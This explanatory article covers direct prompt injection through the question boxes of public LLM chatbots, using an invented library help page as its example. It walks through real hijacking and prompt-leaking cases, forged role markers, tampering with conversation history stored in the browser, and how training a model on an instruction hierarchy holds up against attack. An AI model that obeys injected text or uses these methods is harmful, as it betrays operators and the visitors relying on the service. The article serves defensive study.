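# Direct prompt injection through the question fields of public LLM services

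## How does a typed question become part of the model's prompt?

Direct prompt injection is an attack on services built around a large language model (LLM), a program that takes text as input and produces text in reply. The attacker needs only the text box available to every visitor. Text entered there makes the model depart from the instructions of the operator, the person or organisation that runs the service.

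Such boxes are now common on ordinary websites. In *When AI Meets the Web*, Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) searched a public archive of web pages for traces of 17 chatbot plugins, which are add-ons that connect a site to a commercial model. They found 10,417 sites with such traces in August 2024 and 17,474 in April 2025, including those of local governments, universities and international airports. The team checked 200 sites by hand and found a working chatbot on 125.

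How an attack on such a site works depends on what happens to the question after the visitor presses Enter. An LLM works on tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and writes its reply one token at a time by continuing the sequence so far. Its context window, according to Anthropic's guide *Context windows*, is all the text the model can reference when generating a response, including the response itself. The window's size is limited to 200,000 or a million tokens in Anthropic's current Claude models. The window is separate from the text on which the developer trained the model. Even a model that learned a great deal about libraries in training may be unable to give a particular library's closing time unless somebody puts the opening hours in the window.

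The main thing the operator adds to the context window is the system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before the visitor's text and that the visitor normally does not see.

Chat models take their input as a list of messages, each with a role that labels where it came from. The four basic roles are "system" for the operator's instructions, "user" for what the visitor typed, "assistant" for the model's own replies, and "tool" for the output of any program the model can call, such as a catalogue search. The role also helps determine which instruction the model should follow when two conflict. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, ranks the operator's instructions above the user's and gives tool output no authority of its own. OpenAI reserves "system" for messages that it adds itself and puts the operator's instructions under a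 fifth label, "developer".

### One question, two ways to send it

In an invented example, a visitor to the Millbrook town library's help page types "What time do you close on Saturday?" into its only question field. The question passes through three stages before it reaches the model. The library's application assembles a request, a chat template (the fixed format that a given model expects) labels the messages, and a tokenizer turns the labelled text into numbers.

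The programmer who writes the application has a choice at the start. The simplest design pastes the question into a single string:

```
template = "You answer questions for Millbrook Library.
            Discuss nothing but the library.
            Saturday hours: 10:00 to 16:00.
            The visitor asks: {question}"

prompt = fill(template, question)
answer = ask_model(prompt)
```

Programmers call this string interpolation. The program inserts the value of a variable into a gap in a fixed text, and the visitor's words then become the last 35 characters of the prompt. For a human reader, the phrase "The visitor asks:" marks where the library's text ends and the visitor's begins, but that phrase is text like the rest, and nothing else in the string marks the boundary.

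Templates with gaps like this are common. In *From Prompts to Templates*, Mao, He and Chen (2025) extracted 2,163 of them from open-source application code collected in January 2024. About a quarter (24.5%) had a slot for a user's question, and roughly 60% of those slots were in the last third of the template, as in Millbrook's. These figures are approximate because a language model did the sorting, and human checkers agreed with it on 81% of a sample of 80.

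The alternative is to send the question as a message of its own:

```
instructions = "You answer questions for Millbrook Library.
                Discuss nothing but the library.
                Saturday hours: 10:00 to 16:00."

messages = [
  { role: "system", content: instructions },
  { role: "user",   content: question }
]
answer = ask_model(messages)
```

Here one field contains all of the visitor's text and nothing else. The request records who wrote each part, and later stages can use this information.

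The difference matters because system messages rank above user messages. If a programmer puts the library's rules and the visitor's text in a single string, both get the higher rank of a system message or the lower rank of a user message, depending on how the string is labeled. A model that has learned to prefer the operator's instructions then can't use the labels to tell which instructions are the operator's.

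Model providers warn mostly about the system-message case. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* advises developers to keep untrusted input out of developer messages, where it would give an attacker "the highest degree of control", and to pass it in user messages instead. The code-hosting company GitHub has turned much the same advice into an automatic check. Its *System prompt injection* rule flags JavaScript and TypeScript programs that put user-controlled text into a system prompt or a tool description, and rates the flaw 7.8 for severity. GitHub announced the rule in July 2026, in a post on version 2.26.0 of its code-scanning engine, CodeQL.

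Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages* likewise tells operators to keep web content, retrieved documents and raw tool output out of system messages, because text placed there gains operator-level authority. But it allows one use that GitHub's rule would forbid. When a user types something while the model is halfway through a long task, the application may relay the words in a system message, phrased as a report of what the user sent. This suits a coding assistant, but a library help page that answers one question at a time doesn't need it.

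### From messages to numbers

The program holds labelled messages as separate objects, but the model receives them as a single sequence of tokens. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that a chat model continues such a sequence, like any other language model of its kind. The chat template therefore writes the messages one after another, with role markers to show where each begins and whose it is.

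OpenAI has published the format for gpt-oss, a family of models that anyone can download and run. In that format, which OpenAI (2025) calls harmony, a message consists of a start marker, the name of the role, a marker for the beginning of the content, the content, and an end marker. Under the separate-message design, Millbrook's request comes out in this order:

1. a short system message with the model's identity, the date and some settings
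2. a developer message with the library's instructions
3. a user message with the question about Saturday
4. a start marker and the word "assistant", with nothing after them

The model answers because the prompt ends with the opening of an unfinished reply, which the model continues. Hugging Face warns that without this opening, some models continue the visitor's message instead.

If the library used the single-string design and sent the string as a user message, its rules and the visitor's question would both be in the third item, between the same two markers.

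Other models use different markers. Hugging Face's guide shows two models fine-tuned from the same base, one with tags around each user message and the other with a tag naming each speaker. The markers vary enough that *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), a study of how role labels affect models' readiness to flag errors, includes an appendix listing the exact markers for every model it tested.

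The tokenizer then replaces the text with numbers from a fixed vocabulary. A sample in the harmony guide includes the sentence "2 + 2 = 4.", which becomes eight tokens: 17, 659, 220, 17, 314, 220, 19, 13. The digit 2 is 17 both times, and 220 is a space. The marker for the beginning of content, 200008, comes immediately before the sentence, and 200002, which signals that the model has finished, comes immediately after it.

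Those two are reserved tokens, also called special tokens. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines them as vocabulary entries that "carry structural meaning rather than linguistic content". The other eight are ordinary tokens, the kind produced from any typed text. The role name is an ordinary token too. In the same sample, "assistant" is token 173781, and it is a label only because it follows a start marker.

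Reserved tokens exist partly for security. A visitor can type the characters of a marker, but in a well-configured system the tokenizer breaks them into several ordinary tokens, and only the template can produce the reserved one. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the standard arrangement in modern chat formats. The protection depends on how the server is set up. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (2026) gives an example in which the same twelve characters can reach the model as one reserved token or as six ordinary ones, depending on how the tokenizer handles them. Both versions decode to identical text, so someone who inspects only the text cannot tell which the model received. Forged markers exploit servers that turn typed markers into reserved tokens, and sometimes work even on servers that don't.

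The separate-message design only partly separates the visitor's words from the library's. The last stage produces a single sequence of numbers, with a few reserved tokens between the library's instructions and the question. Edelman and colleagues describe the whole conversation, tool output included, as "a single stream of tokens". Nothing in the stream enforces the boundaries, so the model has to learn to respect them in training, and it learns this imperfectly.

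### Who controls which stage

If Millbrook rents a model over the internet, as most small sites do, it controls little beyond how the request is assembled. The provider applies the template and runs the tokenizer on its own servers. A library that downloaded gpt-oss and wrote its own software to run it would have to handle all three stages itself, and might get the tokenizer wrong. Ready-made software for running such models usually handles the format.

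The prompt is often assembled by a plugin company rather than by the organization that runs the website. Of the 17 plugins that Kaya and colleagues examined, seven run on WordPress, the website-building software, and contact the model provider from the website's own server. The other ten send the visitor's question to the plugin company, which builds the request and passes it on. A librarian who types instructions into such a company's dashboard may never learn which message role the company puts them in, or what else it sends with them.

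The provider can also add text. OpenAI reserves the right to insert system messages that its customers may not know about. For some Claude models, including Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic adds the available token budget to the system prompt of every request.

### What else is in the window

The visitor's question is usually a small part of what the model receives. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* simulates a session with the programming tool Claude Code, in which a 4,200-token system prompt that the user never sees loads before anything else. Millbrook's question would be about eight tokens long.

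Earlier turns of the conversation also take up room in the model's context window. If the visitor follows up with "And on Sunday?", the application has to send the first question and its answer again so that the model can make sense of the second. Eight of the 17 plugins store this history in the visitor's browser, which sends it back with each new question. Kaya and colleagues found that none of the eight checks whether the history has been altered.

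Instead of writing every rule into the system prompt, the library could have its software search the library's web pages for passages that match the question and add these retrieved passages to the request. Fifteen of the plugins can collect website text for this purpose. Seven insert it as a system message, four as an assistant message, three as a user message, and one as a tool message, which ranks lowest. In the seven that use a system message, a passage from Millbrook's events page would have the same authority as the library's instructions, whoever wrote it.

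If the model can look up a loan or search the catalogue, the request must also describe those tools, giving the name of each function and the details it needs. In the harmony format, the descriptions of the operator's own functions go into the developer message, beside the instructions. The hidden context is all the material that the visitor does not see, including the system prompt, tool descriptions and retrieved passages. It shares the context window with the question, so the model can use it and repeat it in an answer.

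### Where the answer goes

The model's output is also a row of tokens, which the server turns back into text. Some of that text may not be meant for the visitor. The gpt-oss models, for example, generate their reasoning before the answer and label the two parts differently. OpenAI advises operators not to show the reasoning, which has not had the same safety training as the answer. The operator's software picks out the answer and displays it.

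If the visitor asks another question, the answer goes back into the context window as an assistant message. It may also reach people outside the conversation, since Millbrook might let visitors share an answer by link or publish a list of recent questions.

Staff may read the question in a log, though a log can leave out much of what the model received. Thirteen of the 15 plugins that collect website text show the operator the visitor's questions and the chatbot's answers, but not the passages sent to the model with the questions. The provider keeps fuller records, which operators of the WordPress plugins can open with their own account key. Customers of nine of the ten plugin companies cannot see these records.

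## What counts as direct prompt injection, and how does it differ from jailbreaking?

The name "prompt injection" comes from programs that paste a visitor's words into a fixed text, as Millbrook's single-string design does. In September 2022 Riley Goodside posted an experiment with GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that many companies were then building into their products. His prompt asked for a translation from English to French, but the text to translate was an order to drop the task and print a mocking phrase. GPT-3 printed the phrase, and did so again when Goodside tried a longer prompt warning that the text might contain tricks.

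A day after the first experiment, Willison (2022) argued in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* that this was a security flaw, and named it after SQL injection, a long-known attack on databases. A program vulnerable to SQL injection builds its database command by joining fixed text to what a visitor types, such as a username. If the visitor types a command instead, the database runs it. Programs that used GPT-3 joined fixed text to user input in much the same way.

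That same week, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to reply to any post about remote work. Users soon got it to repeat nonsense words and reveal its instructions, which were to respond positively about remote work in the "we" form. It also wrote that "we will overthrow the president if he does not support remote work".

The bot had failed in two ways, which Perez and Ribeiro (2022) treated as separate attacks in *Ignore Previous Prompt*. Goal hijacking makes the model do something other than its task, which in their experiments meant printing a sentence of the attacker's choice. Prompt leaking makes the model reveal the operator's prompt. They attacked 35 prompts from OpenAI's page of example applications with short handwritten inputs. On the most vulnerable of the five GPT-3 models they compared, hijacking worked in 58.6% of attempts when the target sentence was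 "I hate humans" and in 70.0% when it was harmless. Leaking worked less often, in 23.6% of attempts with the best of three wordings and 2.9% with the worst. Nobody would build a new service on those models now, but the results showed that the attack took very little skill.

Both terms are still in use. *AdversariaL attacK sAfety aLIgnment(ALKALI)* (2025) defines goal hijacking as a malicious input P making a model pursue a goal G′ instead of the goal G set by its system prompt S. This definition covers more than the 2022 experiments did, because G′ can be anything the operator did not ask for.

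### Is jailbreaking a kind of injection?

Jailbreaking means getting a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. People often use the term interchangeably with "prompt injection", and specialists disagree about how the two are related.

In *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking*, Schulhoff (2024) wrote that he had always considered jailbreaking a subset of prompt injection until a conversation on X changed his mind. A month later, Willison (2024) complained that people kept writing "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. For Willison, prompt injection requires an application that joins untrusted input to a prompt its developer wrote, while jailbreaking is an attack on the safety filters inside the model. Millbrook's separate-message design meets this requirement, as the single string does, because the chat template eventually joins the messages.

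The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation known for its ranked lists of software risks, takes the opposite view. Its *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* calls jailbreaking "a form of prompt injection" in which the input makes the model disregard its safety protocols entirely. Jailbreaking counts because OWASP defines injection very broadly, as any user prompt that alters the model's behaviour or output in unintended ways. The definition applies whether or not anyone joined two texts, and regardless of whose intentions the model went against. SC Media, a security news outlet, describes OWASP's 2023 definition as narrower but already closely linked to jailbreaks.

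OWASP's 2026 edition seems to keep jailbreaking under prompt injection. A summary of the new list on TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, still gives direct and indirect jailbreaks as main risks in that category. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that injection now means input that alters the model's behaviour in ways the application developer did not intend.

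*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) vocabulary of attacks on AI systems, defines direct prompt injection and jailbreaking separately. Both are direct prompting attacks, in which the attacker is the system's primary user. Such an attack is a direct prompt injection if the user's instructions are appended to those of a more trusted party, such as the application's designer. It is a jailbreak if the attacker wants to get around restrictions on the model's output. Because the first definition depends on how the text enters and the second on the attacker's goal, a message can meet either definition or both. The index at the front of the document is less precise and lists the whole class, including jailbreaks, as "Prompt Injection".

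The survey *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) instead distinguishes the two by what they disguise. It describes a jailbreak as passing off a malicious request as a benign one, and an injection as passing off the user's text as an instruction from the system. This distinction fits attacks that use forged role markers, but it fits Goodside's experiment less well because his text openly contradicted the instructions above it and did not pretend to come from anyone else.

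These differences affect reported injection rates. If researchers type a successful jailbreak into a model with no operator instructions, they can count it as an injection under OWASP's definition but not under Willison's or NIST's.

### Whose rule does the model break?

For an operator, a more useful distinction is that direct prompt injection makes the model break the operator's rules, while jailbreaking makes it break the provider's. An operator's rule, such as Millbrook's "Discuss nothing but the library," applies to one service. A provider's rule, such as a ban on explaining how to make a nerve agent, applies wherever people use the model.

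A visitor who gets Millbrook's chatbot to write a football report breaks only the library's rule. If the visitor gets it to explain how to make a nerve agent, the same message also breaks the provider's rule. Getting that explanation directly from the model, with no operator involved, is a jailbreak but not an injection.

The main reason to distinguish direct prompt injection from jailbreaking is that different people have to fix them. Although OWASP's 2025 page treats jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection, it advises that application developers can build safeguards into their system prompts and input handling, while preventing jailbreaks takes continuing updates to the model's training and safety mechanisms. Millbrook can't make those updates because it rents its model, though it can rewrite its own instructions this afternoon.

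The two categories can overlap. Providers want their models to rank the operator above the user, so every successful injection also defeats something the provider wanted. The categories stay separate only if "the provider's rule" means a limit that would hold whatever the operator had written. In NIST's definition of jailbreaking, however, the restrictions can come from the model's developer or from whoever deploys the model, so the football report might count as a jailbreak too.

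Millbrook's instructions do not mention confidentiality, so a visitor who gets the model to recite them has not broken a confidentiality rule. Perez and Ribeiro's term "prompt leaking" describes the result well enough, but whether the model disobeyed the library depends on whether the library's own instructions count as a library topic. An operator who cares whether the instructions stay confidential should include a rule about it.

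### Four borderline messages

In September 2022, Google offered a chatbot it meant to keep on the subject of dogs. One user reported that it would discuss other topics if she suggested adding a remark about dogs at the end so that the conversation counted. Willison (2022) classified her report as prompt injection. The exchange fits the definition because what the user typed led the model off its assigned topic, even though it doesn't resemble a break-in.

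By the same reasoning, a plain question to Millbrook's chatbot about removing wine stains also counts as direct prompt injection, provided the chatbot answers it. The visitor may not know the rule exists. OWASP's definition includes input that triggers unexpected behaviour by accident, whereas NIST defines injection as an attack. It helps to check how a study treats such cases before relying on its attack success rate, because a test full of similar questions could make a model look highly vulnerable even though answering them does the library little harm.

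Suppose a parent writes to complain that the chatbot misbehaved after her son typed a certain line, and she quotes the line in full. Her message contains the full text of an attack. It is an injection if the model obeys the line, even though she never intended one, but not if the model treats the line as part of her complaint and apologises. A filter that looks only for suspicious phrases can't distinguish the two cases because the wording is the same.

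Text that a visitor pastes from a web page without reading it is harder to classify. The page might contain a hidden instruction to the model, which the visitor copies with the rest when asking for a summary. The instruction arrives as user input, as in direct injection, but a stranger wrote it, as in indirect injection, where hostile instructions reach the model inside material it reads. NIST's definitions don't cover this case, because a direct attack requires the attacker to be the primary user, and an indirect one works through a resource that the attacker controls "rather than through user-provided input".

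OWASP gives a similar example, which it calls unintentional injection. A company puts an instruction in a job description to identify applications written with AI. An applicant who doesn't know about the instruction triggers it by using a model to improve a résumé. OWASP does not say whether this is direct or indirect injection.

The simplest rule for an operator is to classify an injection by how the text enters the application. Pasted text is direct injection if it makes the model depart from the operator's instructions, because the application receives it in the question field and handles it like typed text. The same applies to a link that fills in the question for whoever clicks on it. In both cases the visitor may be the victim, so an operator cannot conclude from a logged injection that the visitor meant harm.

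### First in the vote, outside the top ten in the data

The best-known ranking of the risk also uses OWASP's broad definition. In August 2026, OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications, which again ranks prompt injection first and sensitive information disclosure second. Excessive agency, which means giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs, rose from sixth to third.

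This edition was the first to combine practitioners' opinions with data on actual incidents. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an article on the security company's blog, explains the method. OWASP collected 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 (about 86%) had enough detail to classify. The practitioners' vote counted for 75% of the ranking and the incident data for 25%. According to Cyber Security News, the incidents came from public vulnerability databases and collections of AI-related harms.

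Practitioners voted prompt injection the top risk, but it would have missed the top ten on incident data alone. Misinformation, meaning false or misleading output that people or programs act on, ranked near the bottom in the practitioner vote and near the top in the incident data, and it finished seventh overall.

OWASP calls the gap for prompt injection a "defense effect". Infosecurity Magazine quotes the passage: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". The public count therefore understates the risk. Invicti goes further and takes the low count to mean that the defences are working.

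That may be true of some services, but the corpus cannot show it. The count would also be low if few attackers tried, or if most successful attacks did too little damage for anyone to report. Telling these explanations apart would require the number of attempts and the share that succeeded, and a list of known incidents contains neither. OWASP's argument is also hard to disprove, because it takes a low count as evidence of effort when a high count would have been evidence of danger.

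The explanation also fits large security teams better than small websites. Eight plugins in Kaya and colleagues' study never check the conversation history for tampering, which gives little sign that their developers tried hard to prevent attacks. A library whose chatbot wrote a football report would have little reason to submit the incident to a vulnerability database.

Classification could also lower the count. OWASP's 2025 page lists sensitive information disclosure as a possible result of prompt injection, but disclosure also has its own entry in the top ten. Someone who sorts an incident by its result may file it under disclosure, especially if the public report does not explain how the attacker got in.

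The vote has a different limitation, since it records what practitioners worry about rather than how often attacks occur. Their experience is still useful, particularly where victims don't report attacks. The category they voted on is also far broader than text typed into a website. Invicti notes that the 2026 entry includes instructions hidden in images, audio or video, and injections that persist in a model's memory between sessions. An operator therefore cannot use the category's first-place ranking to estimate how often visitors get past a system prompt through the question field.

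## Why can the model not simply keep instructions and questions apart?

Language models have no equivalent of the dependable fix for SQL injection, the database attack that prompt injection is named after. Forged role labels make the problem worse, but it exists even when every message is labeled correctly.

### How a database keeps code and data apart

Suppose Millbrook also has an ordinary catalogue search with no language model behind it. A visitor types an author's name, and the program pastes it into a command in SQL, the language most databases use:

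```
command = "SELECT title FROM books WHERE author = '" + name + "'"
run(command)
```

The single quotation marks show the database where the name begins and ends. Even an innocent search for O'Brien breaks this command, because the database treats the apostrophe as the closing mark and tries to read "Brien" as SQL. An attacker closes the quotation on purpose and then adds their own command.

A parameterised query sends the command and the name separately:

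```
command = "SELECT title FROM books WHERE author = ?"
run(command, name)
```

The database first parses the command to work out which table to search, which column to check and what comparison to make. At this point the question mark is an empty slot, and the name has had no effect. The database then puts the name in the slot and compares it with the entries in the author column, without ever parsing it. If a visitor types an entire SQL command, the database searches for an author with that text as their name. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C writes that whatever the input, the database engine "can never interpret it as an instruction".

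Millbrook's separate-message design looks much like a parameterised query, since the rules and the question go in separate fields. But the model has no parsing stage in which it settles what the library wants before it looks at the question. It calculates a probability for each possible next token from the whole sequence at once:

P(next token | library's rules, role markers, question, answer so far)

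Everything after the bar is input of one kind, and the role markers have only the effect that training gave them.

The model is also supposed to act on the visitor's question, whereas the database only has to match the author's name. If a visitor adds "Please answer in Spanish", the library probably wants the model to comply. A slot whose contents could never work as an instruction would block that request along with the attacks. The model therefore has to separate the instructions a visitor may give from those a visitor may not, which depends on the meaning of both the library's instructions and the visitor's text.

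### The "inherently confusable deputy"

David C argues that a model contains no data and no instructions, only a "next token" to predict. Training, filtering and marking text as data are therefore all attempts to impose a distinction that the technology doesn't have. David C concludes that there is a good chance nobody will ever remove prompt injection as thoroughly as parameterised queries removed SQL injection.

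The post suggests treating a model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using privileges the attacker lacks. If Millbrook's chatbot could look up any borrower's loans, a visitor might get it to look up a neighbour's. Programmers can fix this flaw in ordinary software, but David C doubts that they can fix it in a model the same way, and so advises designers to limit the damage a tricked model can do.

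The first premise is true of what a model produces, but it proves less than the post suggests. A system that only predicts tokens can still learn to treat the text after one marker differently from the text after another, and researchers can measure how well it has learned this.

The premise supports a narrower claim, that nothing in the model's design guarantees the separation. A parameterised query works for the same reason on every hostile input. Training can make failures rare, but it cannot guarantee that none will occur. Saying "never" also assumes that developers will keep building models as they do now, and some researchers have proposed changes.

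The deputy comparison suits some services better than others. Millbrook's chatbot has no access to loans or any other tool, so an attacker can do little with it except misuse the library's name and run up the library's bill from the provider.

### Teaching the model a ranking

The main attempt to train models to make this distinction predates the NCSC post. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI attributed prompt injection to models giving an operator's system prompt the same priority as text from strangers. They trained models to rank system messages first, then user messages, then the model's own earlier output, and tool results last. OpenAI now gives the order as system, developer, user, tool.

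Wallace and colleagues wanted the model to follow instructions in a lower-ranking message if they fit the higher-ranking ones and to disregard them if they did not, so they built two kinds of training example.

"The Instruction Hierarchy" used a model to write compound requests, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, and split them into compatible instructions. It placed these in messages of different rank and trained the target model to answer as if the whole request had been in the system message.

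The researchers trained the model to respond to conflicting instructions as if it had never seen the lower-ranking one, and to refuse if that left no sensible answer. They set a stricter rule for tasks such as translation and summarising, where the model should treat every instruction in the user's text as material to work on. Under this rule, the model should respond to Goodside's 2022 experiment with a French translation of his order to stop translating.

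To produce the correct answers for these stricter tasks, the team added a system message telling a model to treat any instructions in the text as data. They discarded the cases where the injection still worked, then trained on the remaining answers without that message.

Wallace and colleagues applied this training to GPT-3.5 Turbo and compared the result with a version that had similar training but no hierarchy examples. Robustness rose by as much as 63%, with the largest gain against attempts to extract the system prompt. It rose by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of the training, including jailbreaks. Simply describing the hierarchy in a system message worked far less well. The trained model also refused more harmless requests on two test sets designed to look like attacks. The researchers expected it to remain vulnerable to strong adversaries.

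Outside testing soon supported that expectation. In July 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger tested the instruction hierarchy in OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and concluded that system instructions were "still not a security boundary", as Willison reported in *Breaking Instruction Hierarchy in OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini*.

OpenAI's later work gives the ranking a mathematical definition. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, start with B₀, the set of all possible responses, and go through the roles from the highest rank to the lowest. If Cᵢ is the set of responses that role i would accept, then

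Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if they don't.

At Millbrook, the operator's rule allows only responses about the library. Some of those are in Spanish, so a request for Spanish narrows the set. None of them is a football report, so a request for one changes nothing. If a visitor asked for both in one message, the formula, applied literally, would discard the request for Spanish too, though a sensible librarian would probably decline the football report in Spanish.

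Training a model to follow this rule is hard because it may break the rule only because the task was too difficult, or score well by refusing anything that mentions a password. Guo and colleagues therefore used very simple tasks that a short program could mark, such as including a certain word or keeping a PIN secret. During training, an attacking model wrote the conflicting message, tested it on the current version of the model and revised it. Some tasks contained harmless requests that looked forbidden, and refusing them counted as a failure.

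After this training, GPT-5 Mini's score on a separate set of conflicts between system and user messages rose from 0.84 to 0.95. The team also paid 127 people to attack both versions, with bounties for success. They succeeded in 36.2% of tasks against the original and 11.7% against the retrained model, even though they made more attempts per task against it (an average of 52, compared with 33).

Despite these gains, the retrained model did worse in chat. Its answers won 66% of comparisons with an older OpenAI model, down from 71%, and a measure of users' preferences fell from 0.46 to 0.40. Leaving out the harmless-request tasks made the model slightly more robust, but its average helpfulness score in safety tests dropped from 0.773 to 0.613.

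Another experiment supports David C's conclusion. When Guo and colleagues trained an attacking model against the finished version, the attacker's success rate started low and rose as training continued.

### How often do models side with the operator?

*Control Illusion* (2025) tested six leading models of the time and found that dividing a prompt into system and user messages did not reliably determine which instruction the models followed, even in simple conflicts over formatting.

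Results from 2026 are better, though uneven. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), from the security company HiddenLayer, tested 32 model configurations on 499 conflicts between system and user messages, five times each. For example, a system message might forbid a word or topic, and the user would then ask for it directly or make a request that invited it. The models followed the system message 84.6% of the time on average, with each category of rule weighted equally. GPT-5.4 scored 98.3%, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.1%, and the open-weight Qwen 3 235B scored 60.4%. The average without any conflict was 96.6%, so a few of the failures may be ordinary mistakes.

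Models followed rules like Millbrook's, which limit them to a permitted topic, 97.1% of the time, but they obeyed a ban on all tool calls only 53.2% of the time. On a matched set of direct requests, compliance rose from 78.3% to 93.2% when the system message stated the rule more firmly and told the model to ignore attempts to override it.

These tests are mostly conflicts rather than determined attacks. Each has a single user message built from a template, and nobody reads the refusal and tries again.

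OpenAI tests its models against a stronger attacker, a model called GPT-Red. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (TechRepublic) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks in August 2026. By October, OpenAI was reporting 99.99% robustness to direct injection for GPT-6 Sol, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026).

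Rates this low are evidence against the claim that training only hides the problem. But they do not amount to the guarantee that a parameterised query provides, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Over a thousand attempts, a failure rate of 0.05% gives an attacker a 39% chance of success, and a rate of 0.01% gives nearly 10%.

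Real attempts aren't independent, so these figures are only illustrative. A thousand copies of a useless message may all fail, while someone who learns from each refusal may succeed in far fewer attempts. As TechRepublic points out, OpenAI's percentages describe attempts in its own test environments, not the likelihood of a breach in a live service.

### Position, role or label?

Besides having a different role from a question, a system prompt usually comes first and often reads like a policy. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, varied these features separately while keeping the wording of the instructions fixed. Agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 wrote 1,080 scenarios from a written guide, and the researchers reviewed them. The instructions in each scenario conflicted, so no single reply could satisfy them all; for example, they might ask for different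 ways of capitalising the same name. A program scored 1,887,356 replies from fourteen open-weight models, most of them tested with step-by-step reasoning both off and on.

The table gives the range within each model family, as a share of the replies that followed one of the competing instructions. In the first two columns, a user's instruction conflicted with a saved note. In the last column, the operator's instruction came first, in the system or developer message, and the conflicting instruction came later.

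| Model family | First line wins, same message | First line wins, separate messages | Operator's line wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 72–90% | 25–48% | 6–17% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 80–95% | 23–63% | 12–42% |
| gpt-oss | 75–76% | 53% | 63–76% |

The Qwen models usually followed whatever came after an operator's instruction rather than the instruction itself. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to follow the instruction hierarchy, which probably explains much of the difference, but the model families also differ in chat format and other respects.

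The results in the first two columns complicate the usual advice to send the question as a separate message. Millbrook puts the library's rules before the question in a single message, and the model tends to follow the earlier instruction in that arrangement. However, Laddha and colleagues did not test an operator's rules against a question this way, and they used short, plain instructions that did not disguise the boundary between texts. Their result justifies testing both designs on the model in use, but not returning to pasting the rules and question together.

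The role itself sometimes had the opposite of its intended effect. When the task was to call a tool or write a file, an operator's line succeeded less often in the real system message than as labelled text in a user message. This held for every model and setting, with drops of 6 to 49 percentage points. However, the chat templates place tool descriptions in the system or developer message, so moving the line also changed its position relative to them. The drop never appeared in formatting tasks, which had no task tools and are closer to a library help page. In those tasks, the developer role raised the operator's success on gpt-oss by 11 to 14 points.

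Whichever instruction the models followed, their replies seldom mentioned the conflict. At most 2.9% of the scored replies to two-way conflicts flagged it or hedged, so an operator reading the answers would rarely notice that the model had not followed a rule.

### What happens inside the model

In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) looked for the conflict in the model's internal calculations. They first tested eight open-weight models on 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as answering in JSON (a data format) or in plain English. Each model followed either kind of instruction at least 94% of the time when it appeared alone. When the instructions conflicted, the rate at which models followed the system message ranged from 10% for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, to 96%.

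To isolate the effect of the role, the team subtracted the rate at which a model followed the first instruction when both instructions were in one user message. The system role raised that rate by 45 points for Gemma 4 31B and 20 for gpt-oss-20b, but lowered it by 29 points for Llama 3.1 8B. The effect was close to zero for Gemma 3 27B, possibly because its chat template has no system role and joins the operator's text to the user's message, even if the operator sends them separately.

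The researchers then recorded Llama's activations, the numbers the network computes at each token, just before it began to answer. A simple classifier used these to predict which instruction the model was about to follow, with 97% accuracy on a measure where guessing scores 50%. A classifier given only which instructions conflicted and how they were phrased reached 80%.

The team also added a fixed pattern to the activations in one layer while the model wrote, which raised the share of coherent replies that followed the system message from 13% to 53%. This worked on one model and four pairs of instructions, though not in every case. Some of the altered replies were distorted or oddly short.

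So the model represents more about the conflict than the phrase "only the next token" might suggest. But the classifier detected which side the model would obey, and any model that sometimes obeys one side and sometimes the other must carry that information somewhere. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) divides the task of following a hierarchy into identifying the relevant instructions, working out which ones the hierarchy overrides, and responding accordingly. Llama's activations contained the result of a decision, but they don't show that the model had first correctly sorted the operator's instructions from the user's.

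### Building the separation into the model

In an ordinary model, the word "Saturday" starts out as the same list of numbers, called an embedding, whether the library or the visitor wrote it. Only its position and the surrounding tokens, including the role markers, indicate who wrote it. One proposal, which Guo and colleagues credit to Tong Wu and colleagues, adds a second embedding to each token to mark its role.

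Even with a clearer label, the model must still learn what to do with it. Balp-Straffon and colleagues cite research by Zihao Wang and colleagues, which found that attempts to train a hierarchy into models, including attempts of this kind, often teach superficial shortcuts instead of real role separation. Laddha and colleagues, describing the same research, say that one such shortcut is to rely on how close a text is to the start of the input.

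*Multi-Stream LLMs* (Su, Yang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and gives each role a separate stream of tokens. The system prompt, the question and the answer run side by side, each with its own position numbering and learned embedding. But when the model writes a token, it can draw on all earlier positions in every stream, so the visitor's words still influence the answer directly.

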